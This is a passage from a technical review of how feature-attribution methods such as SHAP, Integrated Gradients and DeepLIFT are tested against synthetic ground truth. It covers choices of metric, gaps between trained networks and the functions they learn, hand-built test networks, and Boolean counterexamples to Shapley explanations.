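Setting k equal to the number of active features uses information that people explaining a real model don't have. If five features are active, precision can't exceed 0.5 when the method lists ten features, and recall can't exceed 0.4 when it lists two, though the other measure can reach 1 in each case. A single "recovery" figure is therefore ambiguous unless the tester states its denominator. Longer lists also include more active features by chance. A random list of 25 features out of 50 contains half of the active ones on average.

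When k is smaller than the number of active features, the tester needs the exact Shapley values to decide which features belong on the true top-k list. If the values ranked k and k + 1 are almost equal, a negligible error can swap them. Reporting recovery for several values of k would show whether the score depends on one such near-tie. The section on trained models discusses the gap needed to guarantee the correct list.

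A short list also captures little of the total attribution if it is widely spread. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Aumann–Shapley value, a relative of the Shapley value, to divide a measure of online activity among 1.67 million users of the social network Bluesky. For one topic, the 1 per cent of users with the most followers received only 3.7 per cent of the attribution, while the 90 per cent with the fewest received 76.4 per cent. Users with many followers received more per person, but even an accurate list of a few leading users would omit most of the total. Sparse teachers avoid this problem because, by design, a few features receive all the attribution.

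### Ranking each input or ranking the average

A tester can rank the features separately for each input and average the recovery scores, or average the absolute attributions over all inputs and rank once. Suppose a teacher has four features, of which 1 and 2 are active, and a method gives these absolute attributions:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
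| Input A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 and 3 |
| Input B | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 2 and 4 |
| Average | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 and 2 |

Ranking each input separately gives an average recovery of 0.5, while ranking the averages gives 1. The separate rankings test whether individual explanations are right, and the single ranking tests whether the method identifies the important features across a dataset. Averaging signed attributions is usually a mistake because positive and negative values cancel. For a linear teacher whose inputs average zero, every feature's average attribution would be close to zero.

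Mohammadi and colleagues ranked each input separately. Heidari and colleagues don't describe this step, but their results suggest that they did too. With k = 10, a single list can score only 0.9, 1.0 or another multiple of 0.1. If each seed had produced one list, scores averaging 0.98 would have a standard deviation of at least 0.036, but the reported figure is 0.02. Each seed's score must therefore be an average over several lists, unless k was not 10. (The figures after the ± sign can't be standard errors, because 0.20 over 100 seeds would imply a standard deviation of 2 for scores between 0 and 1.)

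### What other metrics reward

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two attribution vectors and ignores their lengths. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between their entries, so large attributions usually dominate it. The Kendall correlation compares two rankings by adding 1 for each pair of features that both put in the same order, subtracting 1 for each pair they put in opposite orders, and dividing by the number of pairs. A top-k version can count only the pairs among the k features with the largest true attributions.

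These metrics can disagree completely. Suppose the true Shapley values are (10, 2, 1, 0, 0), estimate A is (10, 0.2, 0.1, 2, 1), and estimate B is (2, 3, 4, 0, 0).

| Metric | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error | 1.81 | 14.8 |
| Top-3 recovery | 1/3 | 1 |
| Kendall correlation, true top three | 1 | −1 |

Estimate A is exactly right for the dominant feature but assigns most of the remaining credit to two irrelevant features. Estimate B has the right three features in its top three, but in reverse order. B does better on top-3 recovery, and A does better on the other three metrics. The Kendall result depends on which pairs count. If all ten pairs of features count, with zero for a tie, A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.3.

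*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* reports that its method ranks agents in agreement with sampled Shapley values in three simulations where sampling was feasible. Comparing rankings is suitable for studying which agents matter most, but agreement doesn't establish that the amounts attributed to each agent are right. The sampled Shapley values also contain sampling error, unlike the exact values of a synthetic teacher.

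Heidari and colleagues' tests on the diabetes dataset show the metrics disagreeing in practice. For interactions among three features, the appendix gives these averages over 89 inputs:

| Method | Sampling budget | Cosine similarity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 50 | 0.00 | 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | 1,000 | 0.20 | 2.12 × 10⁻⁴ |
| TN-SHAP | none after fitting | 0.14 | 1.84 × 10⁻⁴ |

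Permutation sampling has the lowest error of the three, but its cosine similarity is 0.0000 with a standard deviation of 0.0000, and neither score changes with a budget of 100. It probably returned zero for every interaction because the budget was too small to estimate any of them. The true interactions are small, so an estimate of zero has a small error. If so, TN-SHAP and KernelSHAP-IQ both had higher squared error than a method that returned only zeros.

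Cosine similarity can hide errors when one or two features dominate. For single features on the same dataset, KernelSHAP-IQ with a budget of 50 scored 0.983 and TN-SHAP scored 0.994, but KernelSHAP-IQ's mean squared error was more than twice as large. Even when the estimated vector has the right length, a cosine of 0.98 means the error is about a fifth of the length of the true vector.

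## Models fitted to synthetic data and networks built by hand

A formula is enough to test methods that only need inputs and outputs. Other methods pass credit backwards through the layers of a neural network, so they need a network to explain. The usual solution is to generate data from a known function, train a network on the data, and compare the network's attributions with the function's exact Shapley values. However, those values describe the function, while the method explains the trained network, which never quite matches the function.

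### The training gap

Suppose the true function is f = x₁, and the data include a second input, x₂. Both inputs are standard normal, and their correlation is 0.99. A network that learns ½x₁ + ½x₂ fits the function closely, with an R squared of 0.995. At the input (1, 1), the function's interventional Shapley values are 1 and 0, but the network's are 0.5 and 0.5. A method that explains this network perfectly would appear to have an error of 0.5 on each feature when compared with the function's values.

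Correlation makes such a large gap possible. If the two inputs were independent, a linear model with the same R squared could give x₂ a weight of at most 0.07.

Even a network with perfect accuracy may not have learned the intended function. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training data while ignoring the objects at the centre. Researchers still assume that a network learns what they intended. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, for example, uses pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books with geometric shapes added, and calls it reasonable to assume that the trained network bases its decisions on the shapes.

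### Two answers for correlated inputs

Correlation also changes the correct attributions, as the previous section showed. Take f = x₁ again, where the two inputs are standard normal with correlation 0.8 and both equal 1.

| Rule | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

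If x₂ were −1 instead, the observational values would be 1.4 and −0.4, since x₂ would then point to a low x₁.

The training gap affects the two rules differently. For the network ½x₁ + ½x₂, both rules give 0.5 and 0.5, which is 0.5 away from the function's interventional values but only 0.1 away from its observational ones. An observational coalition value is an average over realistic inputs, so its mean squared error across the data can't exceed the network's own. The interventional rule also uses unrealistic combinations, such as a high x₁ with a low x₂, where the training data hardly constrain the network.

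### XAI-Bench

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) avoids the training gap by computing the reference Shapley values from the trained model. Its library, XAI-Bench, draws features from a known distribution, generates labels with a formula and trains a model on the result. Because the distribution is known, the library can sample values for the absent features conditional on the present ones, which is rarely possible with real data. It then enumerates every coalition to compute the model's observational Shapley values, so it works only for models with few features.

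For normally distributed features, the formula for the conditional mean gives the 0.8 in the example above. The printed formula for the conditional variance has a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, so it gives 1.64 instead of 0.36. A linear model would not reveal the error because it needs only the mean. For f = x₁², the printed formula gives v({2}) = 2.28 instead of 1. The library's code may be correct, but this case is easy to check.

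The main score is the correlation between a method's attributions and the exact values. The table shows the results for a neural network trained on a nonlinear additive function whose features have a correlation of 0.5.

| Method | Correlation with exact Shapley values |
|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 |
| SHAP | 0.810 |
| LIME | 0.711 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 |
| Random attributions | 0.004 |
| L2X | −0.014 |
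| breakDown | −0.127 |

SHAPR estimates observational Shapley values, while SHAP treats the features as independent. SHAP's lower score therefore partly reflects this difference in value function rather than poor estimation. L2X was also at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues trained it on 1,000 samples, while its designers had used a million.

Correlation can also be high when attributions differ greatly. In the two-feature example, the interventional values (1, 0) and the observational values (0.6, 0.4) have a correlation of exactly 1.

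The ranking of methods changed with the metric. The method breakDown had the worst correlation but the best score for monotonicity, which measures whether features have larger effects in the order the method ranks them. Its monotonicity score was 0.562, but random attributions scored 0.525, so that metric hardly separates good methods from useless ones.

Liu and colleagues also built a synthetic version of a real wine-quality dataset, matching the correlations among its 11 features. For a decision tree trained on it, SHAPR scored 0.945 and SHAP 0.825. They recommend interventional values for explaining why a model refused a loan, and observational values for learning about the data, such as which genes affect the response to a drug.

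*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* also derives its ground truth from the trained model, but it removes only one part of the input at a time, and the resulting scores are not Shapley values. Because the data are synthetic, a part such as a bird's wings can be removed without making the image look unnatural.

### The geoscience benchmark

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, derived the correct attributions from the synthetic function and tried to train a network that matched it closely. Their inputs are artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 458 grid points and the same correlations as real observations. The output, which represents a region's climate, is the sum of 458 functions, one per grid point. Each function is made of straight-line segments and equals 0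 when its input is 0.

The ground-truth attribution for each point is the value of that point's function. Since the points don't interact, these attributions are the zero-baseline Shapley values, though the paper doesn't use that name. Interventional Shapley values would be each function's value minus its average. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a follow-up for image-processing networks, uses the same additive construction and notes that its ground-truth attributions are valid only if the baseline is a blank image.

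Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network on 900,000 maps, and it explained just over 99 per cent of the variance in the test outputs. They then measured the correlation between each method's map of attributions and the key. Three of the best methods averaged about 0.8:

- Occlusion sets one input to 0 and records the change in the output.
- Integrated Gradients averages the network's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance.
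- Input × Gradient multiplies each input by the slope at that input.

Occlusion would score exactly 1 on the original function, and so would Integrated Gradients apart from numerical error, so their lower scores on the network must come from differences between the network and the function. Input × Gradient would not be exact even on the function. For example, if a point's slope is 1 up to x = 1 and 3 beyond it, its contribution at x = 2 is 4, but Input × Gradient gives 6. All three methods scored about the same on the benchmark, so it couldn't distinguish the exact methods from the inexact one.

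A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 64 per cent of the variation in the key, whereas the network explains 99 per cent of the variation in the output. Neighbouring temperatures are highly correlated, so the network can probably put too much weight on one grid point and too little on the next with little loss of accuracy. Repeating the experiment with independent inputs, an option the paper mentions, would show how much of the shortfall these correlations explain. In a comparison that isolates the effect of fit, Input × Gradient averaged about 0.55 on a linear regression that explained 65 per cent of the variance.

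Some failures clearly came from the attribution method. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, gives every input the same sign as the prediction, however well the network is trained. In one example, it marked the whole Atlantic as positive when the true contributions there were negative.

### The AGOP-IxG benchmark

The gap is harder to control in classification. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) proposes a method like Input × Gradient that first filters the gradients, keeping the directions in which the network's output varied most across the training data. The paper tests the method on three tasks with 20 features and three classes.

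In the linear task, each class's score is a weighted sum of the first five features, and the label is the class with the highest score after some noise is added. The network's test accuracy was 92.1 per cent, and Katakam evaluated only inputs that the network classified correctly. The last column gives the share of attribution that went to the 15 irrelevant features.

| Method | Top-5 recovery | Rank correlation | Share on irrelevant features |
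|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.915 | 0.696 | 0.172 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.895 | 0.707 | 0.066 |
| SHAP | 0.801 | 0.642 | 0.160 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.685 | 0.559 | 0.245 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.643 | 0.521 | 0.299 |

In the linear task, each feature's ground-truth attribution is computed by multiplying its weight by the difference between its value and its mean, taking the absolute value, and dividing by the sum of these absolute products over all features. Before the division, the results are the absolute Shapley values with the average input as the baseline.

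But a network can't learn those weights from the class labels, which depend only on the differences between the scores. A feature with a weight of 1.5 in all three classes never changes the label, yet the key still gives it credit in every explanation. In one run the filter kept two directions, which hints that the network learned only the differences. Three unrelated sets of weights would normally span three directions, and subtracting their average from each set leaves two.

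The share of credit given to irrelevant features is also ambiguous. Katakam reports 100 per cent training accuracy and concludes that the test errors on the two nonlinear tasks come only from noise in the labels. But fitting every noisy label suggests that the network memorised some of the noise, perhaps by using irrelevant features. A faithful method would then give those features some credit and score worse as a result. AGOP-IxG's low share could mean that it explains the network more accurately, or that its filter hides part of what the network does.

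The ground-truth attributions for the nonlinear tasks are Input × Gradient applied to the true score, not Shapley values. For the score x₀x₁ + x₂ at the input (1.2, 1, 1), Input × Gradient gives 1.2, 1.2 and 1 before rescaling, while the zero-baseline Shapley values are 0.6, 0.6 and 1. The feature x₂ therefore ranks last under Input × Gradient but first under Shapley values, so a method that computes Shapley values exactly would be penalized.

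In that task, top-k recovery uses k = 6, but this score depends on only three features, so the other three in the true list are tied at zero. A method that found the right three and ordered the rest at random would score 0.59 on average, so AGOP-IxG's 0.521 and SHAP's 0.478 are closer to the practical maximum than they look.

### XAI-Units: one behaviour at a time

Setting a network's weights by hand removes the training gap, because the network then computes the known function. *XAI-Units* does this for a collection of small tests, each isolating one kind of behaviour, as unit tests do in software. For comparison, it also trains ordinary networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons on the same data.

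Three of the tests are a weighted sum, an interaction in which a 0-or-1 switch changes another feature's weight, and a conflict in which a switch cancels another feature's effect. The table gives the mean squared error of the hand-built network first, then that of the trained one.

| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.055 / 0.068 |
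| KernelSHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.470 / 0.574 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.175 / 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.175 / 0.061 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 0.175 / 0.108 |
| Error of the network itself | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.032 | 0.000 / 0.160 |

All five methods were exact on the hand-built weighted sum, so their small errors on the trained version must come from training.

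The other two answer keys are not Shapley values, because they remove the features in one fixed order. Suppose a feature equals 1, and its weight is 1 with the switch off and 3 with it on. With the switch on, the output is 3. The key removes the feature first, so the feature gets 3 and the switch gets 0. Averaging over both orders gives Shapley values of 2 for the feature and 1 for the switch, so an exact Shapley method would fail the interaction test.

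The same problem arises in the conflict test. If a feature adds 2 and a switch cancels it, the key assigns them 2 and −2, while their Shapley values are 1 and −1. Returning zero for both would give four times the squared error of returning the Shapley values. The ratio of the reported errors, 0.175 and 0.055, is not far from four, so most of the error in Shapley value sampling probably comes from the key.

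KernelSHAP did much worse than Shapley value sampling on the conflict test, although both estimate the same quantity. The more likely cause is a small sampling budget, as in Lu and colleagues' interacting game, because the test has 20 features. *XAI-Units* instead attributes the result to KernelSHAP's linear surrogate.

### The error in a software library

*XAI-Units* includes a test of DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity at a baseline input. Some features in the test add the same amount to the score of every class. They can't affect the predicted probabilities, so a correct method should assign them zero attribution. The version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a widely used software library, had an average error of 62.9.

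The DeepLIFT paper recommends explaining the scores that the network converts to probabilities, then subtracting each feature's average contribution across the classes from its contribution to each class. Captum makes this correction only when the user explains the probabilities. Switching to the scores reduced the error to 0.991, and adding the correction reduced it to 0.000.

Captum's default version had an error of only 0.002 on the trained network, so testing trained networks alone would have missed the fault.

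The answer keys also need checking. One test is meant to catch methods that give a feature no credit when its value of 0 is informative, such as a heart rate of 0. But the printed key measures the effect of setting the feature to 0, so it also gives no credit to a feature that is already 0. The code may use a different baseline.

### AttributionLab: counting coloured pixels

Zhang and colleagues built larger networks by hand, including one with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. It identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. The first part contains a detector for each colour, which outputs 1 if a pixel's red, green and blue values all match that colour's exactly and 0 otherwise. The next part adds up the matches to give each colour a score, and the last step converts the scores to probabilities.

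The answer key marks pixels of the chosen colour as positive, pixels of the competing colours as negative and the background as irrelevant. It doesn't contain Shapley values, but before the conversion to probabilities, and with the background colour as the baseline, each pixel it marks as positive has a Shapley value of 1 and every other pixel has 0.

Methods passed if their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 0.5. The results depended heavily on the settings:

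- Integrated Gradients and Occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a dark grey, but failed with black, a common default.
- LIME, which treats groups of pixels as single features, passed or failed depending on the software that divided the image into groups.
- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

Zhang and colleagues also used the network to test metrics that need no answer key. One of these, the Insertion metric, adds pixels in order of attribution and measures how quickly the output rises. Its ranking of the methods correlated at 0.42 with the ranking from the answer key. When the researchers made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, the correlation fell to 0.02. For two similar metrics, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47 and from 0.81 to 0.65.

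### Do hand-built networks resemble trained ones?

Zhang and colleagues don't claim that passing their test proves a method reliable, since a method that works on one network may still fail on others. A failure refutes the claim that a method works on every network of some kind, but only if the hand-built network is of that kind. They concede that theirs doesn't fully resemble a trained network. Its detectors respond to one exact colour out of 16.8 million and ignore a shade one unit away, whereas a trained network would usually respond to similar shades in similar ways.

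In the conflict test in *XAI-Units*, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network but 0.060 on the trained one, although the trained network reproduced the function less accurately. This is probably because the conflict in the hand-built network reduces the slope of a hidden neuron to zero, which removes the credit for both features. A trained network probably spreads the conflict over many neurons, so some of the credit remains.

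A hand-built network can also make a method look more accurate than it would be on a trained one. Integrated Gradients had no error on the hand-built interaction but an error of 0.084 on the trained version, close to that of Shapley value sampling. Methods that use only inputs and outputs are less prone to this problem, because their results don't depend on how a network computes its answer.

A software bug, like the one in Captum, is worth fixing no matter which network it was found in. A failure that depends on an unusual arrangement of neurons may never occur in practice, so testers should look for it in trained networks before rejecting the method.

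### White-box additive models

A trained model can also provide the correct attributions directly. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that are sums of separate parts, each depending on only a few features. The value of each part is its true contribution, even if the model has learned the wrong function. They tested 2,000 randomly generated formulas, as well as additive models and neural networks trained on real datasets.

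If a part depends on both x₁ and x₂, its value doesn't determine how much credit each feature deserves, so the test compares that value with the sum of the two attributions. A method could give all the credit to x₁ and still score perfectly. The test may also have to combine parts that share a feature. If one part uses x₁ and x₂, another uses x₂ and x₃, and a third uses x₃ and x₄, the test can check only the total for all four features.

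Exact interventional Shapley values always pass this test once the average value of each part is added back, because efficiency guarantees the correct total for every group. SHAP did best on every real dataset, with a cosine distance from the key of 0.003 or less for tabular data and 0.049 for images of handwritten digits. Every method got worse as Carmichael and Scheirer added features and interactions. For SHAP, this decline must come from estimation error rather than from a flaw in the Shapley value.

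SHAPR did worse than SHAP here, the reverse of the XAI-Bench result. For an additive model on one housing dataset, SHAPR's distance from the key was 0.111 and SHAP's was 0.001. The value functions probably explain part of the reversal. SHAPR gives credit to unused features that are correlated with used ones, which matches the key in XAI-Bench but counts as an error here.

### Finding the cause of a low score

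The source of the answer key determines which explanations of a low score a tester can rule out.

| Test | Source of the key | Possible causes of a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Mamalakis and colleagues; Katakam | The original function | The network, the method, or a key that defines attribution differently |
| Liu and colleagues | The trained model | The method or its value function |
| *XAI-Units*; Zhang and colleagues | A hand-built network | The method, its settings or code, the definition of the key, or an unusual network |
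| Carmichael and Scheirer | The parts of an additive model | The method or its value function |

When a network has few enough features to enumerate, a tester can measure the training gap by computing exact Shapley values for both the function and the network. Suppose a network trained on f = x₁ learns ½x₁ + ½x₂, and a method gives 0.45 and 0.55 for its two features at the input (1, 1). The exact interventional value of the first feature is 1 for f and 0.5 for the network, so training accounts for 0.5 of the total error of 0.55 and the method for 0.05.

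## Boolean and non-separable functions as a challenge to the standard

Critics of the Shapley value have based much of their case on very small functions of a few binary features, where the arithmetic is easy to check by hand. The dispute is over whether the exact Shapley values are good explanations, and therefore whether they should serve as the correct answers when testing attribution methods.

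### Truth tables as teachers

A Boolean function takes inputs that are 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. Its truth table lists the output for all 2ⁿ inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, describe how to get exact Shapley values from the table when every input is equally likely:

1. For each coalition, find the rows that match the input on the coalition's features.
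2. Average the outputs in those rows to get the coalition's value.
3. Put the coalition values into the Shapley formula.

With 12 features, there are 4,096 coalitions, and computing their averages takes 3¹² (531,441) table lookups in total. The work grows roughly as the number of rows to the power 1.6, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the table but exponential in the number of features. Huang and Marques-Silva consider tables of 30 to 40 features realistic for a single function. The interventional and observational value functions agree here because the features are independent.

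Each table in the University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* has 12 Boolean features and contains all 4,096 possible inputs once. The first few features determine the label, and an extra column lists the relevant features for each input. The Würzburg researchers used the data to test explanation methods on deep neural networks that compute basic Boolean functions, and found that explaining them was "no trivial task" for these methods.

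A complete truth table narrows the gap between the trained network and the function. If the network labels all 4,096 inputs correctly, its classifications match the function's on every possible input. However, its output probabilities may still differ from 0 and 1, and many attribution methods explain those probabilities.

One of the datasets uses XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the first two features is 1. Knowing either feature alone leaves the average output at ½, so a linear regression on the whole table gives both features a coefficient of zero. The exact Shapley values at (1, 0) are ¼ for each of these two features and zero for the other ten.

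XOR's output depends on both features at every input. For other functions, a tester has to decide what "relevant" means before listing the relevant features for a single input.

### The OR example

Let f = x₁ OR x₂, which is 1 unless both features are 0, and explain the input (1, 0). The average output over all four inputs is 3/4. It is 1 if x₁ = 1 and 1/2 if x₂ = 0, and the output at (1, 0) is 1. The Shapley values are therefore:

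φ₁ = ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1/2) = 3/8

φ₂ = ½(1/2 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = −1/8

Huang and Marques-Silva object to values like the second one. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature makes it insufficient, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Here x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so the only minimal sufficient set is {1}. Feature 2 is irrelevant in this sense but has a Shapley value of −1/8.

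The null-player axiom still holds, because feature 2 is not a null player: adding it to the empty coalition changes the value from 3/4 to 1/2. Irrelevance depends only on whether a feature is ever needed to guarantee the output at one particular input.

Conversely, a feature can guarantee the output and still have a Shapley value of zero. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example using a small decision tree that returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, yet the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂. Fixing x₁ first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, while fixing it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, so the two changes cancel.

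### How often the mismatch occurs

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables at all 16 inputs, which makes about a million explanations.

| Pattern | Cases | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero value | 781,696 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute value than a relevant one | 105,184 | 61.72% |
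| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 43,008 | 11.90% |
| The first and third patterns occur at the same input | 5,728 | 3.96% |

The mismatch is less common for a single explanation than the percentages suggest, because each function has 16 chances to produce one. The ranking error in the second row affects about 10 per cent of inputs, and the combination in the last row affects about half a per cent. The first pattern is almost unavoidable, since a feature that isn't needed at one input will usually still change some coalition's average.

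The ranking errors are harder to dismiss. In one of the paper's examples, the output is 1 if x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is 1 unless exactly one of the other three features differs from the pattern (0, 0, 1). At the input (0, 0, 0, 1), changing any one of features 2, 3 and 4 flips the output, while changing feature 1 does not. The exact Shapley values are −0.172 for feature 1 and 0.120 for each of the others. If a top-3 test treated features 2, 3 and 4 as the correct answer and ranked features by absolute value, a method that computed these values exactly would score 2/3.

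Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public datasets with 6 to 10 Boolean features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 31 per cent of the 3,200 inputs, with rates from 3 to 59 per cent across the datasets. No relevant feature had a Shapley value of zero. The datasets are artificial logic problems, such as parity and a six-bit multiplexer, so they don't show how common the mismatch is in ordinary applications.

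On the same trees, the SHAP package ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 3.5 per cent of inputs. That is surprisingly low, since ten features have only 1,024 coalitions. But the package used a random sample as background data, while the exact values used every input, and even a small difference in values can reorder features that are nearly tied. The ranking result may therefore be a poor measure of how accurate the package's values are.

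### Changing the value function

The critics have changed their diagnosis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that some coalitions should not count. A year later, Létoffé and colleagues blamed only the value function and kept Shapley's averaging. Their replacement function assigns a coalition 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the idea to the study of voting power, in which a voter gets credit for turning a losing coalition into a winning one.

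For the OR function, the new rule gives feature 1 all the credit at (1, 0). A zero baseline does the same at that input but fails at (0, 0), where the output is guaranteed only if both features are fixed:

| Input | Average output | Zero baseline | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3/8 and −1/8 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| (0, 0) | −3/8 and −3/8 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Under the sufficiency rule, a feature's Shapley value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Fixing another feature can make an insufficient set sufficient but never the reverse, so marginal contributions are never negative and cannot cancel. If a set's value is the average output instead, contributions can have either sign and cancel, as they did in the decision tree.

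The sufficiency rule discards information about size and direction. Suppose f = 10x₁ + x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the input is (1, 1). The interventional values are 5 and 0.5. To apply the sufficiency rule to a numerical output, the user must choose the largest change to ignore. If this limit is 0.5, both features are necessary and each gets 1/2. If it is 2, feature 1 gets all the credit. Neither result shows that feature 1 has ten times the effect of feature 2.

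The new values can also be harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for a class of Boolean circuits whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. When the function is given as a truth table, both kinds can be computed in polynomial time, so a tester can use either as the correct answers.

They also tried a milder change, which replaces the output with 1 if it matches the original prediction and 0 otherwise, then averages as before. On six small decision trees, the SHAP package ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 4 to 15 inputs per tree, and the modified version never did. But the change has no effect on OR at (1, 0), where the output is already 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, so feature 2 still gets −1/8.

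### Is the average output the wrong thing to explain?

A defender of the usual Shapley values can accept all these calculations. Learning only that x₂ = 0 lowers the expected output of the OR function from 3/4 to 1/2, so x₂ carries information about the output even though x₁ = 1 makes it unnecessary. The value of −1/8 measures x₂'s contribution to the difference between the output and its average. The sufficiency rule tests whether known features guarantee the output, which may matter more to someone who wants to know whether a decision could have gone the other way.

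This defence works less well for people who read Shapley values as a general measure of importance. Huang and Marques-Silva quote earlier proponents of Shapley explanations, who said that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" scores zero. A user who also assumes the converse, that a zero score means no influence, would conclude that x₁ has no influence in Létoffé and colleagues' decision tree, although x₁ alone guarantees the output.

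Another possible objection is that the counterexamples are toys. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges this but notes that exact values are infeasible to compute for complex classifiers. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) adds examples with continuous inputs and outputs, including a continuous function of two variables in which one feature again guarantees the output but gets a Shapley value of zero, while the other gets 1/2. The mismatch therefore isn't confined to Boolean functions, but these functions were still designed to produce it.

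Létoffé and colleagues also quote a defence of SHAP based on its record in published research and its more than 34,000 citations. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and argue that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of studies that relied on SHAP. This recommendation goes further than the evidence, because the counterexamples don't show how often a real study would have reached a different conclusion. The doubts have nevertheless spread beyond explainability. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper about database queries, accepts them and proposes other measures derived from the Shapley value.

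Létoffé and colleagues (2026) compare SHAP with nuSHAP, their program for estimating the sufficiency-based values, on 11 datasets. Their measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. When they rank SHAP's values by absolute size, the average agreement ranges from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which overstates the disagreement on the smaller datasets.

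The comparison can't show which program gives better explanations, because each estimates a different quantity. In these tests, nuSHAP also judged sufficiency from a sample of inputs, treating a set of features as sufficient if no sampled input had the same values for those features but a different output. When there are many features, few sampled inputs match a large set, so an insufficient set can pass because the sample contains no counterexample.

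### Shapley Sets and inseparable groups

Another challenge concerns how to divide credit between interacting features. In *Shapley Sets*, Sivill and Flach (2023) consider f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where the features are independent with mean zero. All three Shapley values are 1, because features 2 and 3 share the product's value of 2. They accept that this is a sensible way to divide the change in the prediction, but argue that it misrepresents the model, since changing x₂ or x₃ alone has twice the effect of changing x₁.

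Their method gives the product's full value of 2 to the pair. It first looks for groups of features whose effects aren't additive. For two sets A and B, it measures the change in output from making each set present, and compares the sum of these changes with the change from making both present. If the two differ by more than a tolerance, the sets interact, and the method splits B in half to find which of its features are responsible. The number of tests grows roughly as n log n. Each group's attribution then equals its Shapley value with the group treated as one player.

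Sivill and Flach tested Shapley Sets on three functions of seven features. One was 2x₀x₂x₃ + 4x₄x₅ − 3x₁² − x₆, and the others included a ratio, a sine and the signs of products. They computed exact Shapley values by enumeration for 100 inputs to each function. These exact values had reported average errors of 0.335, 1.143 and 0.540, while Shapley Sets had zero error on all three functions.

This result was inevitable because the answer key assigns the joint value of a group to every feature in the group. For 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the correct answer is 2 for each feature. These values add up to 4, but the output is 2, so an attribution that satisfies the efficiency axiom can't match the key. Shapley Sets matches the key whenever it finds the right groups. The experiment therefore tests how well the method finds groups and leaves open whether joint credit is a better explanation.

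Joint credit also becomes less informative as groups grow. For x₁x₂x₃, the method returns one number for all three features, and Sivill and Flach concede that this is not useful as an explanation. The same problem arises for a chain such as x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄, where all four features end up in one group even though x₁ and x₄ never appear in the same product.

### Opposite verdicts on the same output

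Carmichael and Scheirer's test compares the joint value of interacting features with the sum of their attributions. For 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the exact Shapley values are 1 and 1. They add up to 2, so they pass the test with no error. Sivill and Flach's key has a value of 2 for each feature, so under that key each Shapley value has an error of 1.

Changing the key can therefore reverse the result for both the OR function and the product:

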